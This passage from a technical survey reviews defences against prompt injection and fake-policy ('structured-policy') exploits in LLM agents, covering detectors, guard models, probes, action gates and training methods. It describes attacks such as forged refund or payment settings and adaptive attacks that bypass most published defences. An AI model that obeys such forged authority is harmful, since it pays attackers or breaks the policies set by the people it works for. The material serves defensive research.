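No published experiment on any of these designs appears to report a separate detection rate for structured-policy exploits, so the evidence comes from detectors tested on other attacks. The closest label is structured-data disguise, a technique in the *SoK* catalogue in which the attacker uses tags or data fields to present text as trusted data or as a notice to the model. Researchers could use the catalogue's labelled examples to test detectors on this technique separately.

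### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Because attacks are usually rare, most flagged inputs can be harmless even when this rate is very low.

Suppose the invented shop receives 10 million messages, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages. Only about 1% of the flagged messages are attacks, and blocking every flagged message would stop about 105 harmless messages for each attack.

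The shop could run a second check on the flagged messages only. Suppose this check catches 95% of the attacks it reads and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |
| With a second check that confirms 1% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| With a second check that confirms 20% of false alarms | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |

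With the second check, the shop misses five more attacks. This check can be slow and expensive, since it reads only about one message in a thousand. But it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as in the last row, so the two checks should work in different ways.

Agents add another problem because they read many tool results during one task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each harmless result had an independent 5% chance of causing an alarm, ten results would cause at least one alarm 40% of the time. Twenty results would do so 64% of the time. A detector's false-positive rate per message can therefore look acceptable even if the detector interrupts a large share of tasks.

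Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate: m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α), where α is the highest acceptable rate and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If α and δ are both 5%, the minimum is 59 cases. For the 0.1% rate in the shop example, with the same δ, it is 2,995, more harmless cases than many tests of detectors contain.

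### Rules that match policy-like text

The simplest detector searches text for a list of patterns. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) uses ten patterns to screen documents used by a system that recognises network intrusions. One pattern matches announcements of a changed security policy, and another matches directives in HTML or metadata. Others match override commands and claims that someone has already verified an event as harmless. The detector also measures each document's similarity to eight handwritten examples of injections, which may catch some attacks that avoid the listed patterns.

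*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reviewed recent open-source detectors and found that every widely used one relied on some combination of handwritten patterns, a trained classifier and a search for similar past attacks.

Patterns take very little computation to run, and a developer can see why a message matched. But a pattern for labelled settings would flag both the fake refund block and a customer who pastes an order confirmation in the same format to ask about it. An attacker could also avoid the pattern by writing the false policy in ordinary sentences. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes a rule-based detector in its comparison only as a lower bound for trained ones. No published test appears to give detection and false-positive rates for rules against structured-policy exploits.

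### Small text classifiers

A trained classifier can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared fifteen such classifiers, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These models are small enough to screen every tool result before an agent reads it.

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the material they would screen in an agent. To get harmless tool results, Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, without an attacker or a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled every result that changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors.

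| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
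| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm rates use each detector's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test set. This favours the detectors, because a developer would have to choose the threshold in advance. The harmless AgentDojo set has only 339 tool results, so a detector with no false alarms there could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%.

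A detector's success on one test was a poor predictor of its success on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Much of the difference arises because its public training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught those 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time, so having seen the wording did not help it find the same attack inside a tool result. Detectors seem to work best on text laid out like their training examples. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent tests, had trained on agent-style inputs and shared no data with any of the three test sets.

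One of AgentDojo's attack templates imitates a system message, which makes it the closest of Liu's attacks to a structured-policy exploit. The results combine this template with four others. Across all five, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of attacks and PIGuard caught 7.9%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that these detectors would catch the fake refund settings. The score from Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector, rises with the harmfulness of the request and hardly changes with the structure of the text. Mildly worded instructions hidden in ordinary documents received an average score of 0.005 from the 86M version and 0.070 from ProtectAI v2. The surrounding document lowered ProtectAI v2's score, while the same amount of meaningless padding raised it. A refund limit contains no harmful request and would normally arrive with an ordinary customer message, so both weaknesses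 could matter.

Unfamiliar subject matter can cause similar failures. One classifier that Shire and Kim trained found nearly all the attacks in most test conditions but only 43.5% of those in text about code. The way researchers assemble training data may contribute. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points out that some public datasets contain only malicious or only harmless text, so a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack.

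### False alarms on harmless structured text

Structured-policy exploits are especially hard to detect because honest developers use the same formats, sometimes for the policies they give to detectors. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for stopping coding agents from leaking confidential data, for example, compares a policy in plain language with the same policy in JSON. A fake refund block could be identical to a genuine one except for who wrote it, and a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information.

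Several classifiers wrongly flag structured text that contains no instructions. AgentDojo's tools return YAML and τ-bench's return JSON. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a short message confirming a password change. A single false alarm can end a task, and Liu calculates that ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. The format can't be the only cause, since Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the same results.

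Shire and Kim studied harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. (F1 combines the share of attacks a detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.) The same detector flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Its mistakes depended mainly on whether a prompt had the surface structure of an injection, and less on where the prompt came from. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the detector would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

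Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Changing the threshold did not let any of the three classifiers that Shire and Kim trained keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. A shop that wanted fewer false alarms on its own order records would probably have to train its classifier on order records.

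Rule files, which configure coding agents, are harder still to classify, because even genuine ones consist almost entirely of instructions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested five detectors on 100 harmless rule files and 100 malicious ones. PromptArmor flagged many of the harmless files because it asks a language model whether a text contains an injection, and that question is too broad for such files.

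Telling a detector where a text came from may be necessary for recognising false authority, but it isn't enough to make the detector accurate. In the refund example, the application could tell the detector that the block arrived in a customer's message. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, already receives the role and source of each text, but it still flagged 10.6% of the harmless AgentDojo results and, at the stricter threshold, caught only 20.1% of the attacks.

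### Guard models that read a written policy

A guard model is a language model that receives a written policy along with the text to check. The developer can change what it looks for by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, works this way and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *PolicyGuard*, the smaller version is the main classifier and receives the policy file as its system prompt.

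In the most recent test of gpt-oss-safeguard, from November 2026, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (*Iris Content Guard*) compared it with other detectors on 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers from English conversations. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items. The smaller version caught 66.1% of harmful requests but only 35.4% of harmful answers. The larger version caught slightly fewer, at 62.3% and 31.0%.

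Allowing false alarms on 10% of safe answers raised the smaller version's detection rate for harmful answers from 35.4% to 67.4%. The model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a slightly stricter threshold discards many correct alarms. This makes the model hard to use for developers who need very few false alarms.

Reasoning also takes more computation. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item and used three times as much computation as the classifier Iris Content Guard. Iris Content Guard learned one fixed policy during training, so it doesn't read a policy or generate text. At the 5% limit, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. Its developers at Reflection AI also wrote the policy and built the test, which probably helped it. Its lead was smaller on four public sets of requests that they filtered to match the policy, where its average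 F1 was 0.94, against 0.89 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

Neither result covers structured-policy exploits. The policy's 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, don't include prompt injection, and the conversations contain no tool calls. A developer could write a policy against customer messages that claim to change the shop's settings, but no published test of this appears to exist.

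Experiments with agents suggest that guard models miss many requests that are wrong only in context. In *SafePro* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard was 50.5% accurate when given a policy written for unsafe tasks in professional settings. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy, was 10.9% accurate.

A guard model may also rely less on the supplied policy than it was designed to. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that an unsafe example violated, which made the correct verdict "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. If the shop dropped its 20-dollar limit, a guard like this might still enforce it.

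A fake policy can also mislead the guard model, since the model reads the attacker's text in the same prompt as the real rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) tries to prevent this by putting the trusted policy in the system message and the conversation in a separate region marked as untrusted. Each rule has an identifier, and the verdict lists the rules that the conversation broke. Its 4-billion-parameter model judged 89.3% of cases correctly on one test set, AdaptiveSafety, and 71.8% on another, DynaBench. These figures measure how well it applies policies in general. Like the instruction hierarchy, the separation relies on the model to respect the boundary between the two regions.

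### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also starts from written rules for its Constitutional Classifiers, but uses them to create training data. The rules, called a constitution, describe permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates many synthetic examples from them, and Anthropic combines these with large collections of harmless text to train the classifiers. To cover a new threat, the company revises the constitution and generates more data. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

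Attackers found ways around this arrangement by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to disguise its answer. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes a disguised answer easier to interpret. It applies the idea of a second check:

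1. A probe reads the model's internal activity throughout every exchange and produces a score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange and produces its own score.
3. The system combines the two as z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier) and stops the answer if the result is too high.

On past jailbreak attempts, the scores of the two stages (the probe and the Haiku classifier) agreed less than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Because the two stages' mistakes overlap less, the second stage can correct more of the first stage's false alarms.

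For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with blocking turned off. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If attacks were as rare as in the shop example, at least 98% of those flags would still be false. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% rate with 0.38% in the original 2025 study. But their own table lists 0.073% for the previous generation, so the improvement may be much smaller. An intermediate version with two stages but no probe had a lower rate, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much compute to run.

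The paper measures robustness by counting the serious failures that human attackers found, not by a detection rate. A serious failure was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

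All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reading answers helps a classifier catch a fake policy used as a jailbreak, because it can recognise the dangerous answer whatever the prompt looked like. This doesn't help in the refund case, where the answer is an ordinary sentence about a refund. Anthropic would need a constitution that covered false claims of authority, and no published test appears to include one.

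### Probes that read internal activity

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe takes these activations as its input, so it needs very little extra computation. Because a probe needs access to the activations, only the organisation running the model can use one.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on several kinds of text. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

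| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
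| Missed attacks rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was about as accurate overall as Gemini and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8% worked slightly better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

Long prompts were the main technical problem. An earlier type of probe missed 87.9% of the attacks in them because it averaged its evidence over the entire prompt, so a short harmful request had little effect on the result. The selected probe averages over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

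*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe from Reflection AI. A red-teaming agent produced much of the probe's training data. The agent can send messages, change tool results and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. With up to 256 queries per goal, it got the company's model Beam to meet 84 of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54 for PAIR. A language model then divided the conversations into chunks and labelled each chunk, so the probe could learn which parts of a conversation were harmful.

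On 6,282 test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. A prompted language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks with its threshold set in the same way. The probe's first percentage counts chunks and its second counts conversations, so they can't go directly into a base-rate calculation. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, probably because far fewer of them resembled cyberattacks.

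The probe slowed Beam less when it ran on an extra graphics processor. In that setup, Beam produced 0.6% less text per second with 64 users. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan's red-teaming agent had used successfully on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not look for ways around it.

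These results concern harmful cyber requests, whereas Gao tested probes on prompt injection. The probes read the activity of a small agent in AgentDojo after it had received an injected tool result and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 successful attacks. At a threshold meant to limit them to 10%, two other monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. The test was small, just short of Gao's minimum of 40 cases, but it shows that a probe can rank attacks well overall and still miss them all at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms low.

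Probes like those Ye and colleagues trained to identify roles might offer a more direct test for structured-policy exploits, by detecting when a model represents a customer's message as a system message. No one appears to have published a detector of this kind with a measured false-positive rate.

### PICO, a design that names Policy Puppetry

One proposal does address imitation policies by name. Shortly after HiddenLayer's report, Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, described a language model with a built-in detector and used Policy Puppetry as one of their examples. PICO processes the system prompt S and the user's text U in separate parts of the model, then combines them:

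F(S, U) = α · E(S) + (1 − α) · E(U)

E(S) and E(U) are the model's internal representations of the two texts, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A database of security knowledge and a component trained to recognise attacks can each raise α. If α reaches 1, the user's text, including any fake policy in it, has no influence on the answer.

Goertzel and Yibelo prove that the combined representation stays close to the system prompt's whenever α is close enough to 1 during an attack. The proof assumes that the detector has already recognised the attack, which is the hard part. A false alarm would also make the model disregard the customer's entire message, including any legitimate request.

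The PICO paper predicts few false alarms on harmless text that mentions policies or settings, but it reports no measurements. Its examples are hypothetical, and it leaves experiments to future work. No one appears to have tested PICO since.

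## Experiments on blocking actions and on training models to ignore false authority

A detector has to recognise malicious text, which is hard when a forged policy looks the same as a genuine one. Developers can instead check what an agent is about to do, regardless of the text that prompted it, or train the model to give forged authority no weight.

### NOMOS: turning a written policy into checks on actions

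An agent acts through tool calls, such as a call to a payment tool with an amount and an account number. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe software that turns a written policy into a gate, a program that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. The software prepares the gate in four steps:

1. It splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, using conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
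3. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. The software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Once the rules are ready, the gate runs in microseconds without a language model. It uses only facts from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer.

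The checks in the third step matter because a gate enforces a bad rule exactly as written. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another proposed rule would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight. The software repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop because of faults like these. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

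A working rule can still be wrong, so the software also replays the rules over records of earlier runs. In a telecom example, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of 49 such requests in runs where the agent had done its job properly.

Yu and colleagues first tested the gate with simulated airline and shop customers and no attacker. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The share of the agent's changes to bookings or orders that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Most of the shop's remaining violations involved clauses that the software had missed or only partly covered.

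### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings: a bank, a travel agency, the chat program Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar. The first version paired 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and the version in use in 2026 has 949. All the attacks are indirect injections.

To determine whether an attack succeeded, the benchmark mainly inspects the simulated accounts and files afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

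AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each setting. They revised the bank's policy after seeing which harmless tasks it disrupted, which probably makes the bank's result in the last column look better.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
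| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate did not make the agent harder to fool. In the bank setting, the agent tried to carry out the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attacked runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. In another 144 runs, the attacker also claimed in the injected text that the account holder had approved the payment and that the recipient was already known. Of these tests, this one is closest to a structured-policy exploit. The agent tried to make the call in 61 of these runs, and the gate again blocked every attempt.

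The gate interferes little with payments but is close to useless for an assistant whose job is to act on what it reads. Its main rule in all four settings is that the agent may act only on recipients, links or files that the user has named, except that the bank agent may also pay earlier payees. On Slack, people often ask an assistant to open a link that a colleague posted, and the gate can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted.

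AgentDojo's own defences show a similar trade-off between blocking attacks and completing harmless tasks. In the banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the agent lowered attack success only to 31.9%, but it did not reduce the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. Restricting the tools available for each task lowered attack success to 11.8%, but the agent then completed only 58.3% of harmless tasks.

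### A payment the gate blocks and one it allows

Suppose the invented shop has a second assistant that pays suppliers, and a gate checks its actions against the bank's rules. The owner asks this assistant to pay this month's 300-dollar bill from a packaging company. Someone has added a block of fake payment settings to the emailed bill. The block gives a new account number for the company and lists the change as approved.

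The agent believes the block and calls the payment tool with the new number. The gate looks for that number in the owner's messages and in the shop's payment history, finds it in neither, and refuses. The fake approval makes no difference because the gate never considers it. (If the packaging company really had changed banks, the gate would refuse that payment too, until the owner typed in the new number.)

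Suppose the fake settings instead list a 400-dollar debt to the shop's regular courier. The agent also believes this and calls the payment tool. The courier is in the payment history, so the gate allows the transfer, even though the shop owes nothing. The agent is normally allowed to pay the courier, and the gate's rules don't tie a payment to a particular request.

In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and sent money to someone already in the account's history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, it did so in 11 of 140 runs, sending 41,250 simulated dollars. AgentDojo did not count these transfers as successful attacks, so the 0.0% in the table leaves them out. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested it.

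The payment history is another weak point, because an attacker who sent the shop a small payment might then appear in it as a known contact. AgentDojo's attackers can't do this, so the results don't measure the risk. The company behind NOMOS has published the rules but not the code.

### AgentPolicyForge: a guard that reads the policy

A gate like this needs every rule in a form that code can check. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a language model to judge proposed calls from the policy's wording. Their guard receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system and a description of the tool, but not the outcome of the call.

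A call breaks the policy if it uses a forbidden tool, touches a forbidden resource, or fails a condition such as a limit on the amount. Every violating test case uses an allowed tool, so the guard has to check the details of the call, such as the amount of a 35-dollar refund in a shop with a 20-dollar limit.

The researchers at Amazon Web Services produced the training data in simulated workplaces. An attacker model wrote requests designed to break or respect a given rule, and an agent proposed calls in response without having seen the policy. The software ran each call in a sandbox, and a language model labelled the call using the recorded outcome. The guard began as the open model Qwen3-14B and trained over ten rounds on equal numbers of violations and permitted calls. New attack strategies entered the attacker's collection only after passing a test.

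| Set-up | Attack success, familiar / new groups of workplaces | Harmless requests blocked, familiar / new groups of workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Untrained guard | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard did better on both measures than an agent that had the policy in its prompt, but it blocked more harmless requests than the untrained guard. Training mostly made the guard more likely to block calls instead of asking for verification, which did not stop the call in this test. On familiar workplaces, the untrained guard already flagged 96.7% of violating calls, and the trained guard flagged 96.8%.

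Both groups of workplaces used the same ten kinds of policy, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar policies. On VIOLA, an outside benchmark of records from teams of agents, the trained guard missed 18.8% of the violating records and blocked at least one call in two-thirds of the harmless ones. There were only 18 harmless records, averaging about 15 calls each, and any call could cause a false alarm.

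Like other guard models, this one reads the attacker's text, so a forged policy could mislead both it and the agent. A gate that ignores policy claims doesn't have this weakness. Shang and colleagues tested the finished guard only on a fixed set of attacks, not on attacks adapted to it.

### IH-Challenge: training on conflicts between instructions

Another approach is to train the model not to believe the forgery. Guo and colleagues did this with IH-Challenge. Each task gives the target model a high-priority instruction, such as to answer only in valid JSON or never to reveal a certain PIN. Their attacker model then tries to get the target to break that instruction, and a program judges whether it succeeded.

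The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict. Otherwise, the attacker could win by making a task harder, for instance by expanding a small counting problem to thousands of words, and the target would learn nothing about authority.

The model could also learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "password". To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranking message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

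After training on these tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It improved on three kinds of attack that Guo and colleagues had kept out of training, one of which used fake system messages. The gains also extended to different tasks. On OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public test CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

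The human testers who adapted their attacks to the model made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original, yet they succeeded less often against the trained version. But when the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished target, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

Needless refusals did not rise much. The model's score on harmless versions of the IH-Challenge tasks rose from 79% to 100%, which is unsurprising because it had trained on similar tasks. Its score on harmless versions of TensorTrust, a public test, fell from 91% to 90%. The model did somewhat worse on two other measures. Its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

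The harmless tasks seem to have been essential. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the average score on the tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, a drop that measuring robustness alone would have missed.

### StruQ and SecAlign: separating instructions from data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, had started with a simpler division in *StruQ*, proposing that an application send its instructions and its data to the model separately. Programs do the same with databases to prevent a similar kind of attack. Software puts reserved tokens between the two parts and deletes any imitations of those tokens from the data. The model trains on examples with extra instructions in the data and learns to ignore those instructions.

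Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on the models tested. GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ only taught the model which answer to give. A model can produce so many different answers that making the right one more likely hardly reduces the chance of the wrong one. SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same attacked input x, where y⁺ follows the real instruction and y⁻ follows the injected one. Training lowers this loss:

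Loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the original did. On two models trained with this loss, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ.

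Most of those tests injected the same command, which was to print a fixed word. When *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used more varied tasks, the GCG attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ on two benchmarks and 72% of the time against SecAlign on one of them.

An improved version, Meta-SecAlign, was still the leading defence of this type in May 2026, according to *LocalAlign* (2026). It resists simple attacks much better than persistent ones. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used its method to train Qwen3.6-27B and tested the result on AgentDojo. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 2.2% of cases, but an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 78.8%, hardly less than the 81.3% for the model with no defence.

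The SecPO researchers blame two features of the training. The simulated attacks were weak, and the loss kept the model's behaviour on attacked inputs close to the original's, even though that behaviour needed to change. They replaced the weak attacks with ones that a search agent had improved over 240 attempts. They also redefined π₀ in the loss as the original model's probabilities for the same input without the injection. With both changes, the attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 8.8% of cases, and the model completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

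Meta-SecAlign can also fail against planted instructions that take effect only after a later message from the user. In tests reported in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version never followed such instructions when it first read them, but it did so in 11.8% of cases once the user sent the harmless message that triggered them. Further training would have to include these delayed instructions.

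### Which failures each approach covers

The fake refund settings don't fit the division into instructions and data, because the shop's assistant has to follow a customer's reasonable requests. The shop therefore can't label the whole message as data to ignore. IH-Challenge suits this case better because the instruction hierarchy allows such requests. A permission check in the refund software would also stop refunds above 20 dollars. But neither the check nor the shop's written rule would stop a customer from getting 15 dollars back with an invented story.

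Checks on actions don't stop harmful text in an answer. Four of the five successful attacks in AgentDojo's travel setting got the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which involves no tool call, so the gate could not block them. Training can help. With a safety policy in its system message, the model behaved unsafely in 6.6% of OpenAI's test conversations before training on IH-Challenge and 0.7% after. Filters on the answer can catch some of the remaining harmful text.

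A gate is more dependable than training when a clear rule covers the action, because persuasive text can't change what the gate blocks. Training matters more for actions that the rules allow, like the payment to the courier, because the only protection left is an agent that doesn't believe the forgery.

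## Adaptive tests and proofs about the limits of detectors

Published detection rates mostly come from fixed sets of attacks, whose writers did not know which detector they would face. Suppose the invented shop's detector catches 95% of a fixed set of fake refund settings. An attacker who sends one at random has a 5% chance of getting through. But a customer who rewrites the block after every failure needs only one version that works, and can then reuse it until the shop notices. The detector's score on the fixed set would still be 95%.

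Many tests of detectors, including those by Alfano and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, leave out adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Twelve published defences tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The originally reported rates were near zero for the majority of the defences.

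| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

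On AgentDojo, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked, so secrecy helped little. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

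Some of the successful attacks were structured-policy exploits. Most successful attacks on StruQ impersonated system-level messages, and one that got past Protect AI's detector cited an invented company policy. Many attacks that passed the detectors were not obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also produce many more false positives.

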